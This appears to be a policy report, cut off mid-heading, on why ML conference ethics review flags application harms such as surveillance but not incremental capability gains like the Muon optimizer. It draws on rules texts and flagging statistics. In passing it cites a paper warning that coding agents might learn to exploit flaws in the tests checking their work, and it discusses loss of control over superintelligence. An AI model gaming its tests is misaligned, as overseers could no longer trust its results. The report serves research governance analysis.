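# Why ethics review in machine learning catches harmful applications but not incremental gains in general AI capability

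## What conference ethics review is, and the three papers used as examples

Ethics review in machine learning is a step in the peer review of research papers. When someone on a conference's reviewing committee thinks a submission raises an ethical problem, they flag it, and separate ethics reviewers read the paper and comment on it. The ethics reviewers only advise and do not decide which papers are accepted. NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, introduced ethics review in 2020, and several other conferences now have their own versions.

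### How machine learning research gets published

Machine learning researchers publish their main work in conference papers, while researchers in most sciences publish it in journals. Acceptance at a top machine learning conference counts heavily toward a job or a promotion. The top three are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Each has one main deadline a year. For its 2026 meeting, NeurIPS closed submissions on May 6 and set September 24 for decisions. The field also has journals, such as *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), which accepts papers year-round. NeurIPS (2026) gave 64 TMLR papers a place at its December conference.

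Many authors post their paper as a preprint on a public server such as arXiv before review is finished, and often before they submit it. NeurIPS permits this in its *Main Track Handbook* (2026) but tells reviewers not to look for the preprint, because review is double-blind, meaning that authors do not know who reviews them and reviewers should not know whose work they are reading. Other people can therefore be using a paper's method months before a reviewer forms an opinion of it.

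Authors submit an anonymous paper of up to nine pages. Reviewers, who are researchers in the same area and often have submissions of their own under review, score it for quality, clarity, significance and originality and give it an overall mark from 1 to 6. An area chair finds the reviewers, chases the late ones, leads the discussion and recommends a decision. A senior area chair oversees about ten area chairs, and the program chairs run the process. According to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), submissions rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025.

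Ethics review is separate from scientific review. It begins when a reviewer or area chair flags a paper. Ethics reviewers, who take up to five papers each, then write comments that the authors can answer. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) described the process as neither disciplinary nor punitive. Ethics reviewers mostly suggest ways to reduce harm. The program chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds whatever its scientific merit, but they reserve that for extreme cases.

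### From the 2018 proposal to the 2023 Code of Ethics

Computer science had little ethics review before 2018. Universities had institutional review boards, which approve research on human subjects. But as Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues point out in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), computer scientists rarely dealt with these boards, and the boards consider what a study does to its participants, not what other people later do with the result. A few networking conferences judged the ethics of submissions themselves. In 2015 one of them, SIGCOMM, received a paper on internet censorship. The research had used the browsers of thousands of people around the world, without their knowledge, to test which websites were reachable. After long debate, the committee published the paper with a statement at the top flagging the controversy.

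In 2018, twelve members of the Future of Computing Academy, a group within the Association for Computing Machinery, proposed that reviewers ask about harm to society at large. In *It's Time to Do Something*, the archived text of that proposal, Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues (2021) complained that computer scientists described their work like doctors who report the benefits of every treatment but never the side effects. Their modest remedy was for reviewers to insist that authors discuss the negative effects they can reasonably expect along with the positive ones. As a starting threshold for "reasonable", they suggested that authors address any harm relevant to the paper that has had significant media coverage. Their examples, each involving a recognisable product and recognisable people, included low pay for crowdworkers, the energy that blockchains use, and jobs lost when assistive technology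 replaces a human helper.

They expected authors to object that nobody can foresee all the uses of a technology. They replied that authors already make forecasts whenever they promise benefits in a grant application, and that many uses are predictable. For example, anyone could see years ahead that self-driving vehicles might put drivers out of work. This argument applies much less to a general method for training neural networks, whose uses depend on what people later train.

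Hecht and colleagues argued that conferences should not reject papers for their impacts, even when authors and reviewers alike expect a paper to do more harm than good after allowing for future research and policy. Instead, they thought researchers who keep choosing antisocial projects should find it harder to get a job or tenure, as plagiarists do. They were stricter about grant proposals, since a government has no reason to spend taxpayers' money on work likely to hurt taxpayers.

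In 2020, NeurIPS required every submission to include an impact statement describing the work's possible social consequences, good and bad. The organisers' instructions, reproduced on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, allowed authors to write that the discussion was not applicable if their work was very theoretical or "general enough that there is no particular application foreseen". Taken literally, that exempts a large part of the research that improves AI systems in general. The organisers also promised that no paper would be rejected because of its statement alone. Separately, reviewers could flag papers for ethical concerns, and 13 papers went to ethics reviewers that year.

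Prunkl and colleagues supported the experiment but worried about its timing, since a funder or review board can step in before the research starts, while authors write an impact statement after they have finished. They also worried that the task is hard. They cite a British trial in which nanoscientists applying for grants had to list the environmental, health and societal risks of their projects. Most applicants wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety, and none mentioned a future effect on society. In interviews, they said they felt ill-equipped for the task.

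In 2021 NeurIPS dropped the compulsory section and moved its question into a checklist that authors fill in with each submission. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024), on a trial of an AI helper for authors, describes the checklist as yes/no questions on reproducibility, transparency and research ethics. Answering "no" does not usually lead to rejection. NeurIPS later introduced a Code of Ethics, which its *2026 Conference* page still links to. The Code gave reviewers a definite standard, and they now flag submissions that may breach it.

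### The argument about capability research

Nearly all the harms in this history are application harms, meaning they are tied to an identifiable use, dataset or group of people. Examples include harms from a surveillance system or a hiring tool that marks down women. A reviewer can picture who gets hurt and how.

General capability is how well AI systems perform across many kinds of task, rather than in one application. A paper's capability contribution is how much its method raises general capability or lowers the cost of reaching a given level. A better system for translating legal contracts adds very little to general capability, but a better way to train any language model helps with translation, programming, tutoring, fraud and whatever else people do with language models.

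Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It would be uncontrollable if people could not correct it or shut it down. Researchers disagree about how likely that is. The argument assumes the danger is real and concerns only whether peer review could reduce it.

Peer review might support a publication-based taboo, a shared sense that nobody should do a certain kind of research. Journals and conferences enforce such a taboo through what they accept. Because researchers need publications, most would avoid the forbidden topic without ever having a paper rejected. This works only if the people deciding what to accept can recognise a violation.

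If uncontrollable superintelligence would be a catastrophe, and the field is approaching it through thousands of papers that each make training a bit cheaper or AI agents a bit more reliable, then no single paper could be identified as the cause. A reviewer of one such paper would find that the research mistreated nobody and that the method has no particular user. The method would help train either a medical assistant or a system that nobody can shut down, and nothing in the paper distinguishes the two uses. The gain is modest, another group may publish something equivalent next month, and the preprint is already out.

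ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing*, written for a shared reviewing system in language-processing research, define a substantial ethical issue as an increased risk of harm "outside the current norms" of the field. Raising general capability is the current norm and a good part of what the field exists to do, so a paper that does it does not look unusual. Even a careful, well-informed reviewer who is frightened of superintelligence could have no working test for which optimizer paper to flag. Reviewers told to flag whatever brings superintelligence closer would probably flag almost nothing or almost everything.

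The argument claims that reviewers catch application harms and that they cannot catch capability contributions. Evidence for the first claim is fairly easy to find, since conferences publish some figures on what reviewers flag. For the second, a lack of flags proves little, because the NeurIPS review form has no box for capability contributions. The second claim depends on whether anyone with the paper could measure or foresee its contribution well enough to act on the estimate. The argument would also fail if a cruder rule, such as one based on the amount of computation used, could catch these papers without estimating their contributions.

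### Muon, ScaleRL and SWE-RL

This report uses three recent papers as concrete examples, all of them ordinary good research of the sort the field rewards.

Muon is an optimizer, a procedure for adjusting a neural network's weights (the numbers it learns) after each round of training. Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) presented *Muon* in a post on Keller Jordan's personal website. The usual optimizers, Adam and its variant AdamW, scale the adjustment to each weight separately, while Muon treats the adjustments to a layer as one matrix. If that matrix factors into UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the strength of the adjustment in each direction, Muon keeps UVᵀ and discards Σ so that a few strong directions do not dominate the learning.

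The early tests used small models. In *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, a technical report posted in February 2025, Liu, Su and colleagues at Moonshot AI, a Chinese AI company, and UCLA found that Muon's advantage shrank as models grew. Some weights kept growing during training, which the researchers fixed with weight decay, a method that steadily pulls every weight toward zero. They also rescaled each adjustment to suit the shape of its matrix. With these two changes, Muon matched AdamW using about half the computation. They then trained Moonlight, a language model with about 16 billion parameters, on 5.7 trillion tokens (fragments of words), and released the model and the code. The report opens with a sentence about progress in artificial general intelligence, and nearly everything after it is linear algebra and engineering. PyTorch, a standard software library for neural networks, now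 includes Muon.

The second example concerns reinforcement learning, which trains a language model by letting it attempt problems and rewarding the attempts that succeed. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, a preprint of October 2025 from Meta and several universities, studied what happens to performance as computation increases. They fitted the success rate R after an amount of computation C to an S-shaped curve:

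R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R₀ is the success rate at the start and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the amount of computation at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply it climbs. The study took more than 400,000 hours of processor time. In the largest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours closely predicted the next 50,000. The recommended training recipe, ScaleRL, combines only techniques that other groups had already published. The forecast is useful because some methods that look better in small experiments turn out worse in large ones, and the curve lets researchers find that out from a run that uses little computation.

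*SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) applied reinforcement learning to software engineering. Public code repositories record the problems that people reported, the state of the code at the time and the change that a developer eventually made. The researchers trained a version of Llama 3, Meta's openly released language model, to solve such problems. A simple rule scored each attempt, for example by how closely it resembled the developer's change, so nobody had to grade the answers by hand. The paper appeared in the main conference track of NeurIPS 2025, so it went through peer review at a conference with a Code of Ethics and a procedure for flagging breaches of it.

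## What the written rules ask authors and reviewers to look for

NeurIPS, the conference that accepted SWE-RL, adopted its Code of Ethics in April 2023, according to its *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* (2024). ICML adapted its research ethics rules from that Code, and the journal TMLR adapted its guidelines from an earlier NeurIPS text, so the three sets of rules in force in 2026 overlap a good deal. None lists general capability as a concern, but all three have a passage on general-purpose methods.

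### The NeurIPS Code of Ethics

Part of the Code concerns how researchers treat people and data while they work. Under it, NeurIPS requires authors to pay crowdworkers at least the local minimum wage, to get institutional approval for studies of people, and to respect privacy and copyright. Another part concerns what happens once the research is out in the world, and there NeurIPS lists eight areas of particular concern:

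- Safety: foreseeable ways in which the technology could harm, injure or kill people.
- Security: applications that could open security vulnerabilities or cause serious accidents.
- Discrimination: exclusion from services such as healthcare, education or credit.
- Surveillance: bulk data about people, and the prediction of race, gender or sexuality from it.
- Deception and harassment: fraud, hate speech and the impersonation of public figures.
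- Environment: fossil fuel extraction, higher consumption and greenhouse gases.
- Human rights: work that could deny people privacy, speech, health or liberty.
- Bias and fairness: models or datasets that encode prejudice against a group.

Neither the list nor the rest of the Code mentions general capability or people's loss of control over AI systems.

Most entries tell authors to consider a harm or disclose it. NeurIPS refuses work outright in only two cases. It does not accept "research whose primary goal is to increase the lethality of weapons systems", and it prohibits circulating work that facilitates illegal activity. The weapons clause depends on the researchers' goal, so a general method for tracking moving objects would pass even if missile designers later used it. NeurIPS has no similar clause for AI capability.

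NeurIPS may penalize authors by revoking a paper's publication, passing their names to other conferences and informing their employers. But when it has rejected papers on ethical grounds, it has given the authors guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit.

Authors must state in each paper whether their research conforms to the Code "in every respect", and they usually justify a "yes" by discussing data and human subjects. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) studies how best to build large language models that send each input through a few of many specialised sub-networks. It describes its contribution as methodological and states that the work used curated text, involved no human subjects and released nothing high-risk. *Agentick* (2026), which presents a benchmark for AI agents, cites its synthetic environments and its lack of human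 subjects and scraped data. These are sensible answers to the Code as it stands.

A reviewer who suspects a breach ticks a box on the review form. NeurIPS lists eight kinds of major concern, which roughly follow the Code: human subjects, data privacy, data quality, safety and security, discrimination, deception, environmental impact and human rights. Another box is for concerns so clear that the reviewer needs no expert opinion. NeurIPS tells reviewers that asking for an ethics review means the concern would justify rejection if it proved correct. A reviewer who flagged an optimizer for raising general capability would therefore be proposing to reject the paper because the optimizer works well.

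### The exemption for optimizers

The tenth question on the NeurIPS checklist is about broader impacts. NeurIPS tells authors to think about harms that could arise when the technology works as intended, when people use it as intended but it gives wrong results, and when someone misuses it. It expects many papers to be foundational research with no particular application, but even then it asks authors to point out any direct path they see to a negative application.

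For example, researchers who improve generative models might mention that their method could produce deepfakes for disinformation, but those who develop "a generic algorithm for optimizing neural networks" do not need to mention that it could help people train deepfake generators faster.

Authors see this advice as they fill in the form because NeurIPS puts it in the paper template. Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026) left it in the published version of *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, a study of how people and machines mistake one kind of object for another. They answered "yes" to the question of whether the paper discusses both positive and negative impacts. They explained that the research was foundational, that they saw no direct path to harm, and that the work could help people check whether AI systems are aligned. They seem to have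 read the question as mainly asking whether the work had a direct path to harm.

NeurIPS also suggests ways to mitigate harm, such as restricting access to a model or monitoring for misuse. The last suggestion on its list is "improving the efficiency and accessibility of ML", so an efficient optimizer such as Muon would be partly a way to mitigate harm.

Reviewers meanwhile give credit for the same quality. In its reviewing guidelines, NeurIPS (2026) tells them to judge significance partly by whether others are likely to use or build on the ideas, and it counts improved efficiency toward originality. ICML (2026) asks on its review form whether a paper advances "understanding, capabilities, or practice in machine learning". Reviewers at both conferences thus already make a rough guess at something close to a paper's capability contribution, and a high guess raises the paper's score.

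### ICML's clause on speculative risks and its ready-made sentence

ICML's *Research Ethics* rules for 2026 require authors to make a reasonable effort to identify risks "directly associated" with their methods, application or data. The rules also say that some risks may fall outside a paper's reasonable scope, particularly those from "general-purpose methods being applied in unforeseeable or speculative ways", and that authors need not address these comprehensively. The words "may" and "comprehensively" leave room for a reviewer to hope for a sentence or two on such risks. But a reviewer who asked for a discussion of superintelligence in a paper on a new optimizer would struggle to show that the request was in scope.

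ICML's flag categories include discrimination, with a hiring algorithm as the example, and inappropriate applications, with weapons as the example. Others cover privacy and security, and responsible research practice, such as ethics-board approval. The legal category is the most detailed and lists practices that the EU AI Act bans, including subliminal manipulation and scraping faces off the internet for recognition databases. Plagiarism and other integrity problems go straight to the program chairs instead of through ethics review.

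ICML's review form also has a box marked "Other", which NeurIPS's form lacks. A reviewer worried about general capability could tick it and explain why. But ICML uses these boxes to find an ethics reviewer with the right expertise, and none of the other boxes is close to expertise in forecasting AI progress.

The ICML (2026) call for papers requires an impact statement in every paper, but lets authors copy a stock statement word for word if the consequences of their work are the "well established" ones of advancing machine learning. In it, authors state that their work aims to advance the field and has many potential consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". The ICML (2025) paper template had practically the same text. The organisers encourage authors to consider whether they have more to say, and warn that use of the stock text will be apparent if someone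 later flags the paper. Faster AI progress is a well-established consequence of advancing the field, so an optimizer paper easily qualifies for the stock statement.

### TMLR's account of the difficulty

TMLR is the most candid about the difficulty of assessing ethical impact. It tells authors and reviewers that this impact is hard to assess because it is indirect. Most papers present general-purpose methods, such as optimization algorithms, while the concerns are easier to see in deployed applications, such as surveillance systems. It adds that real-world impact often comes from "the cumulative progress of many papers", which makes it difficult to attribute to any one of them.

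That is a large part of the argument about capability research, and it appears in the guidelines of TMLR, a leading journal. TMLR adapted them from a text that seven researchers prepared for NeurIPS with help from its 2021 program chairs, so the people who drafted the field's rules probably knew of the difficulty early on. But the journal's editors offer no method for dealing with it, and they ask authors to discuss consequences "while avoiding excessive speculation".

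Unlike the NeurIPS Code, TMLR lists damage to people's livelihoods, including through automation, as a harm. A better way to train any language model makes that harm more likely, since language models now do a great deal of paid work. A TMLR reviewer can therefore cite one listed harm that comes from general capability rather than from a single product, although it is very different from loss of control.

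### The rules applied to Muon, ScaleRL and SWE-RL

Muon fits the wording of the NeurIPS exemption almost exactly. Jordan and colleagues presented it in a post on a personal website, so no conference asked them for an impact statement. At NeurIPS they could have omitted any discussion of societal impact, and at ICML they could have used the standard statement.

Moonshot AI's later report on Muon is a less clear-cut case because the company also released a trained model, Moonlight. The NeurIPS checklist has a separate question about safeguards for releasing models with a high risk of misuse, and it gives pretrained language models as an example. A reviewer could therefore ask about Moonlight, but would have no question to ask about the optimizer, which also makes later models cheaper to train.

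The easiest objection to ScaleRL would be its electricity use. The study used a great deal of processor time, the checklist requires authors to disclose the computation they used, and the Code's environment entry covers substantial greenhouse gas emissions. The passages on general-purpose methods cover what AI companies can do with the curve the study found.

SWE-RL gives a reviewer the most to ask about. Its training data came from public code repositories, so licences and copyright matter. A model that fixes software well may also help someone write malware, which is a fairly direct path to a negative application. Under TMLR's guidelines, the reviewer could also ask about programmers' jobs. Authors could address each of these concerns in a paragraph without discussing whether AI agents that program well bring uncontrollable superintelligence closer.

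### What authors of similar papers wrote

Other researchers who work on optimizers, scaling and agent training have filled in similar forms. A few of their answers show how people use the rules, though not how common each answer is.

*AMUSE* (2026), which presents an optimizer based on Muon, answers the broader impacts question with "not applicable", arguing that the impact of a general-purpose mathematical tool depends on its specific application. NeurIPS defines that answer as meaning that the work has no societal impact, which is a different claim. *Phases of Muon* (2026), which compares Muon with a simpler optimizer, describes its work as purely foundational but answers "yes", and includes an impact statement because its results bear on how widely used algorithms behave at larger scale.

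Papers on scaling laws, the formulas that predict performance from the size of a training run, vary more. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) answered "not applicable", on the grounds that its study of the mechanism was not intended to have direct societal impacts. *InfoLaw* (2026) offers a formula for choosing the mix of training data without expensive trial runs, with an average error of 0.15% on mixes it had not seen. It states that the method does not materially worsen problems such as bias or misuse "beyond general improvements in training efficiency". A sceptic would say that these general improvements are exactly the impact in question, and that the statement avoids discussing them. The paper on mixture-of-experts models does list negative impacts, namely that well-resourced organisations might gain most and that someone might use better models for misinformation.

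Agent papers list more risks, most of which involve malicious people or faulty code. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), on training software engineering agents, warns that stronger agents could speed up the writing of malicious software and that agents might learn to exploit flaws in the tests that check their work. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) warns of subtle bugs, the discovery of exploitable vulnerabilities, and a lower barrier to harmful automation.

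*SEAgent* (2025) describes an agent that teaches itself to operate unfamiliar software. The paper counts learning "without human supervision" among the benefits because it saves the work of labelling data. The dangers it lists are spam, automated account creation, surveillance and bias.

Two papers do name accelerating AI capability as a risk. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) mentions a "marginal indirect risk of accelerating capability development". *Agentick* mentions the risk of accelerating autonomous systems without adequate oversight and encourages developers to attend to safety and alignment. So researchers can see the issue and raise it on the existing form, but NeurIPS does not prompt them to. Its examples of negative impact are disinformation, fake profiles, surveillance, unfair decisions, privacy and security. The examples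 are the same for every subject, and even *SpecForge* (2026), on recursive self-improvement for coding agents, has them printed under its answer.

### Whether the exemption is a considered choice

The exemption makes sense because, without it, every paper on optimizers, architectures or learning theory would need much the same uninformative paragraph on deepfakes, fraud and job losses.

Conferences also have few ethics reviewers. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reported that ICML had 56 of them for 24,661 submissions in 2026, or about one for every 440 submissions. They read only flagged papers, but a rule that made general-purpose methods a concern could send them a large share of all submissions.

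The exemption also reflects a sensible division of labour. If a new optimizer makes deepfakes cheaper to produce, the harm will come up again when someone presents a deepfake generator. The generator's developers will know more about that harm, so little is lost if the optimizer's inventors don't discuss it.

This division of labour breaks down for uncontrollable superintelligence. The danger would come from general capability itself, so there may be no later paper whose authors are the obvious people to discuss it. A company that trained such a system might publish nothing. The papers that helped along the way would mostly be about general-purpose methods, and their authors could each rely on the exemption. The drafters chose their example with deepfakes in mind, and the exemption works well for deepfakes. But it also excludes these general-purpose papers from ethical scrutiny, whether or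 not anyone intended that.

The exemption only settles what authors have to write. The authors who described an indirect risk as marginal broke no rule, and any reviewer can still raise the matter. But reviewers have no way to check whether the risk is marginal, and the conference has no rule about what to do if it isn't.

ICML's version of the exemption covers only "unforeseeable or speculative" applications. If most researchers came to regard loss of control as a foreseeable result of more capable systems, the exemption would weaken even if its wording stayed the same.

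### Whether "foreseeable situations" already covers loss of control

A reviewer who wanted to flag capability research under the present NeurIPS Code would probably start with the safety entry. Under it, authors should consider "foreseeable situations" in which people could come to harm through a technology's "direct application, side effects, or potential misuse". These harms include death, and side effects can occur without anyone intending harm. NeurIPS attaches an overview of key concepts in AI safety to this entry as further reading. The reviewer could also cite the security entry, which covers serious accidents after deployment. It is stricter, because authors who see such a risk should recommend or implement protections.

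The wording still fits loss of control awkwardly. NeurIPS asks about situations in which a technology "can be used" to hurt people, but a system that nobody can shut down would be doing harm that no user chose. Muon is also several steps away from any system that could escape control. In 2024, NeurIPS gave its ethics reviewers examples of safety and security concerns, listing the misuse of autonomous weapons, misinformation and deepfakes.

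Ethics reviewers also had to validate or disprove the first reviewer's concern. They could do that for a deepfake generator by looking at its output, but it is hard to see what evidence would confirm that the Muon optimizer makes loss of control more likely.

Even under the broad reading, authors who considered loss of control and then published would have complied, because the safety entry only tells them to consider the harm. Nor would that reading help a reviewer choose between papers. If Muon foreseeably contributes to loss of control, so does nearly any method that makes language models cheaper or better at long tasks. NeurIPS gives reviewers a similar example, a paper that fails to discuss the "dual-use implications" of its method, and lets them either ask for a revision or recommend rejection. For a sound paper on an optimizer, the reviewer would probably ask for another paragraph,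 and the authors could satisfy that request by writing that the risk is marginal and indirect.

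## Which papers get flagged, and what makes a harm visible to a reviewer

Published conference figures on flagged papers show that reviewers catch application harms, but less reliably than people assume when they argue that ethics review misses gains in general capability.

### From a ticked box to a decision

A reviewer who flags a submission on recognising faces in video of crowds can explain the concern in a text field on the ICML review form, which Kim and colleagues reprint. The obvious choice on a NeurIPS form printed in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) would be "privacy and security", which gives surveillance as an example.

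The conference then brings in ethics reviewers. For 2026, NeurIPS gave them two weeks in July and asked for volunteers who could take late requests until mid-August. Authors see the anonymous ethics reviews during the period for responding to technical reviews. NeurIPS does not publicly label a submission as flagged. If it accepts the paper, the authors decide whether to publish the ethics reviews.

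For the face recognition paper, the most likely outcome is a request to discuss surveillance and say where the videos came from. In a more serious case, the chairs can accept the paper on condition that the authors make specific changes.

A lot goes wrong when reviewers first flag papers. In *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, written for ACL Rolling Review, Alikhani and Prabhakaran (2024) complained that a huge majority of flagged papers came with no justification, or with only "None" or "No ethical concerns" in the justification field. Some reviewers had apparently flagged papers to report that they had no ethical concerns.

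### How many papers reviewers flag

In its 2020 pilot, NeurIPS sent a flagged paper to ethics review only if its technical reviews were strong. *The Ethics Board* (2021), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, quotes the organisers' account. Of the 13 papers that qualified, NeurIPS rejected four on ethical grounds and accepted seven conditionally. Some of those seven had to discuss risks more fully, and others had to drop a problematic dataset.

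A year later NeurIPS sent every flagged paper to ethics review, however poor its technical prospects, because it wanted to educate authors as well as filter papers. The chairs reported in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) that reviewers had flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions, or 2.9%. NeurIPS accepted eight papers on condition that the authors made changes, and all eight teams did so. It rejected one paper because the authors could not realistically make the necessary changes before the deadline for the final version.

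The chairs have published different totals for 2022. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reports 419 flagged papers in the main track and 81 in the datasets and benchmarks track. A year later, NeurIPS (2023) gave the 2022 figures as 362 and 112, a total of 474 papers, or 4.37% of submissions. In 2023 reviewers flagged 502 papers, or 3.77%.

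Reviewers flag dataset papers far more often than other papers. In 2022 they flagged a quarter of submissions to the datasets track, and in 2023 they flagged 11%, compared with a little over 3% in the main track both years. This would be expected if reviewers react to people they can identify, since many datasets contain people's faces, voices or messages.

The table shows what reviewers flagged in the main track. One paper can appear under several areas.

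| Area of concern | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, bias and fairness | 34 | 47 | 122 |
| Privacy and security | 51 | 63 | 91 |
| Inadequate evaluation of data and algorithms | 22 | 35 | 83 |
| Inappropriate applications and impact | 52 | 47 | 76 |
| Research integrity, such as plagiarism | 47 | 56 | 63 |
| Responsible research practice | 30 | 30 | 61 |
| Legal compliance | 28 | 17 | 39 |
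| Breach of the Code of Ethics | not offered | not offered | 53 |
| "I don't know" | not offered | 38 | not offered |
| No area named | not reported | 80 | not allowed |
| Papers flagged | 265 | 362 | 395 |

Part of the jump in 2023 is due to NeurIPS beginning to require reviewers to name an area on the form. Flags that would have had no label in 2022 were now counted under one of the categories.

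A reviewer worried about general capability would probably have chosen "inappropriate applications and impact", but we can't tell from the totals whether anyone did. The 2021 chairs' list of the most common issues gives a better idea of what reviewers had in mind. They listed systems that generate fake content, face and voice recognition, datasets that their creators had withdrawn, attacks on live products that researchers had not disclosed to the companies, undocumented bias, badly treated crowdworkers, and data collected without consent. Nearly all of these concern an identifiable use, dataset or group of people, and general capability is not on the list.

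NeurIPS's ethics chairs published totals of ethics flags for 2021, 2022 and 2023. The program chairs' report on the 2025 review process covers submissions, acceptance rates and negligent reviewers, but does not include a count of ethics flags.

ICLR publishes every submission and its reviews, so outsiders can count the ethics flags. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) searched 185,194 ICLR reviews for ticked ethics boxes. They found 107 flagged papers in 2022 and 1,100 in 2026, though some of that rise must come from the conference's growth. Over the whole period, reviewers flagged about one submission in twenty.

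A flag at ICLR does not guarantee that an ethics expert reads the paper. In 2023 the program chairs went through 190 flagged papers themselves, and the ethics committee discussed at least 20 of them in detail. Under the sorting rule that ICLR published, a paper flagged for possible bias in a large language model or another pretrained model went to the committee only if someone had deployed the model or it threatened immediate harm. Otherwise the program chairs kept it. The rule was about bias, but the chairs would probably also have kept a paper flagged for loss of control, since a new training method is not yet deployed and does no immediate harm.

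Flagging rates have been higher at language-processing conferences. At NAACL, a leading one, reviewers flagged 143 of 1,797 main-track submissions in 2021, or 8%. The ethics chairs then removed the spurious flags. NAACL reported that 30 papers across all its tracks still had a chance of acceptance after ethics review. The chairs recommended accepting 11 of them as they stood, accepting 15 with conditions, and rejecting four.

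### Whether two committees flag the same papers

In 2021 NeurIPS ran an experiment in which two independent committees reviewed the same 882 papers. Reviewers on one committee flagged 23 for ethics review and reviewers on the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists.

If the second committee had chosen its 22 papers at random, each would have had a 23 in 882 chance of being on the first committee's list, so the expected overlap would be about 0.6 papers. The actual overlap was three, and chance would produce an overlap of three or more less than once in fifty tries. The flags therefore probably reflected something in the papers, but the second committee still missed 20 of the 23 that the first had thought worth an ethics review.

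Reviewers on the same committee agreed no better. Of the papers flagged that year, 97% were flagged by only one reviewer.

The ethics reviewers did not always agree with the person who raised the flag. For 61% of the papers with two ethics reviews, at least one ethics reviewer saw no ethical issue, and in 58% of those cases neither did. Both therefore saw an issue in about 39% of the papers, neither did in about 35%, and they split on the remaining 26% or so. The 2022 chairs found no apparent ethical issue in 103 of the 419 flagged main-track papers.

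Some flags had little to do with ethics. Bengio and colleagues mention reviewers who flagged a paper for presenting its results badly. NeurIPS accepted 16% of flagged papers, compared with 25.6% of all submissions, perhaps partly because reviewers flagged papers they disliked.

A typical committee catches only some application harms, and it flags many papers that are fine. Reviewers are unreliable about capability contributions too, but the two differ in more than degree, because other people can find out when reviewers have missed an application harm. NeurIPS, for example, found that reviewers had missed a dataset whose creators had withdrawn it for ethical reasons.

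### Keyword searches for papers that nobody flagged

Late in the 2021 review process, the NeurIPS program chairs searched the submissions for the names of withdrawn datasets, such as Tiny Images, a collection of small photographs that its creators had taken out of circulation. They found papers using such data that no reviewer had flagged. They also searched for work on surveillance and on generating faces or voices, and found more unflagged papers. In 2022 the ethics chairs did the same, with keywords that included "surveillance" and "facial recognition". By then NeurIPS had also given authors and reviewers a list of withdrawn datasets.

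These searches work because papers usually name what the reviewer is looking for. Anyone who trains a model on Tiny Images has to name the dataset, or nobody could reproduce the results, and a face recognition paper will certainly use the words "face recognition". Most other papers do not contain those terms, so the list of hits is short. One person can then read each paper on the list to check whether the withdrawn photographs were used for training or only mentioned.

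It is hard to think of search terms that would flag capability contributions. "Efficient", "scaling" and "outperforms" appear in papers on almost every subject, including translating legal contracts, and "language model" would return a large part of a conference. A search for the optimizer "Muon" would be precise, but nobody could have run it before the optimizer had a name, and now it mostly finds papers that use or study it. Searching for bad datasets has a similar limit, since someone must first decide that a dataset is bad. That decision stays useful for years, because every later paper that uses the dataset has the same problem. A new optimizer first appears in the paper under review, so there is no earlier decision for a search to rely on.

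Reading every result of a search for "optimizer" would not help much either, because the reader would still have to work out which papers raised general capability, which was the reason for searching.

### What authors change after a flag

When reviewers flag a paper, its authors may or may not act on the concern. Nishi and colleagues tried to find out what happens to flagged papers after the conference. They searched a publication database for later versions of 1,857 flagged papers that ICLR had rejected or the authors had withdrawn. Titles and coauthors often change, so they ranked possible matches by several kinds of similarity and read the 601 most promising pairs by hand. They judged 446 of these pairs to be the same project.

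For each pair, they found the reviewer's ethical concern, compared the relevant parts of the two versions, and sorted the result:

| What changed between versions | Papers |
|---|---|
| Nothing visible that related to the concern | 217 |
| Mainly the wording, such as limitations or a discussion of harms | 153 |
| Both methods and procedures | 57 |
| Mainly procedures, such as consent or access to data | 14 |
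| Mainly methods, such as data or experiments | 5 |

The top two rows make up 83% of the papers. In the other 17%, authors took steps such as removing identifying details, adding safety evaluations or getting approval from a review board.

The researchers also read the full review history of 25 papers. In most of them, only one reviewer had raised the ethical concern. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still change their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. Three authors agreed to an interview. One had rewritten the introduction and abstract but left the methods and results essentially unchanged. This author said that review was closer to a "coin flip" than a reason to change the research.

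The 83% figure probably makes ethics review look worse than it is. It includes only projects that came back, so it misses anyone who dropped a project because of a flag. Some flags were also mistaken. If about a quarter of ICLR's flags had no real issue behind them, as in the NeurIPS main track in 2022, many of those 217 authors had nothing to fix. On the other hand, some authors may have changed a method for reasons unrelated to the flag, which would make review look better than it is. The study also covers only one conference.

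Even so, most authors did not change how they did the work, although reviewers had identified the concerns and many were fairly easy to fix. This is partly because the review came late, which worried Prunkl and colleagues. In NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process*, the program chairs concluded from their experience in 2021 that a conference committee is not the best group to check compliance with ethical standards and that as much ethics review as possible should happen before submission.

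### What authors foresee

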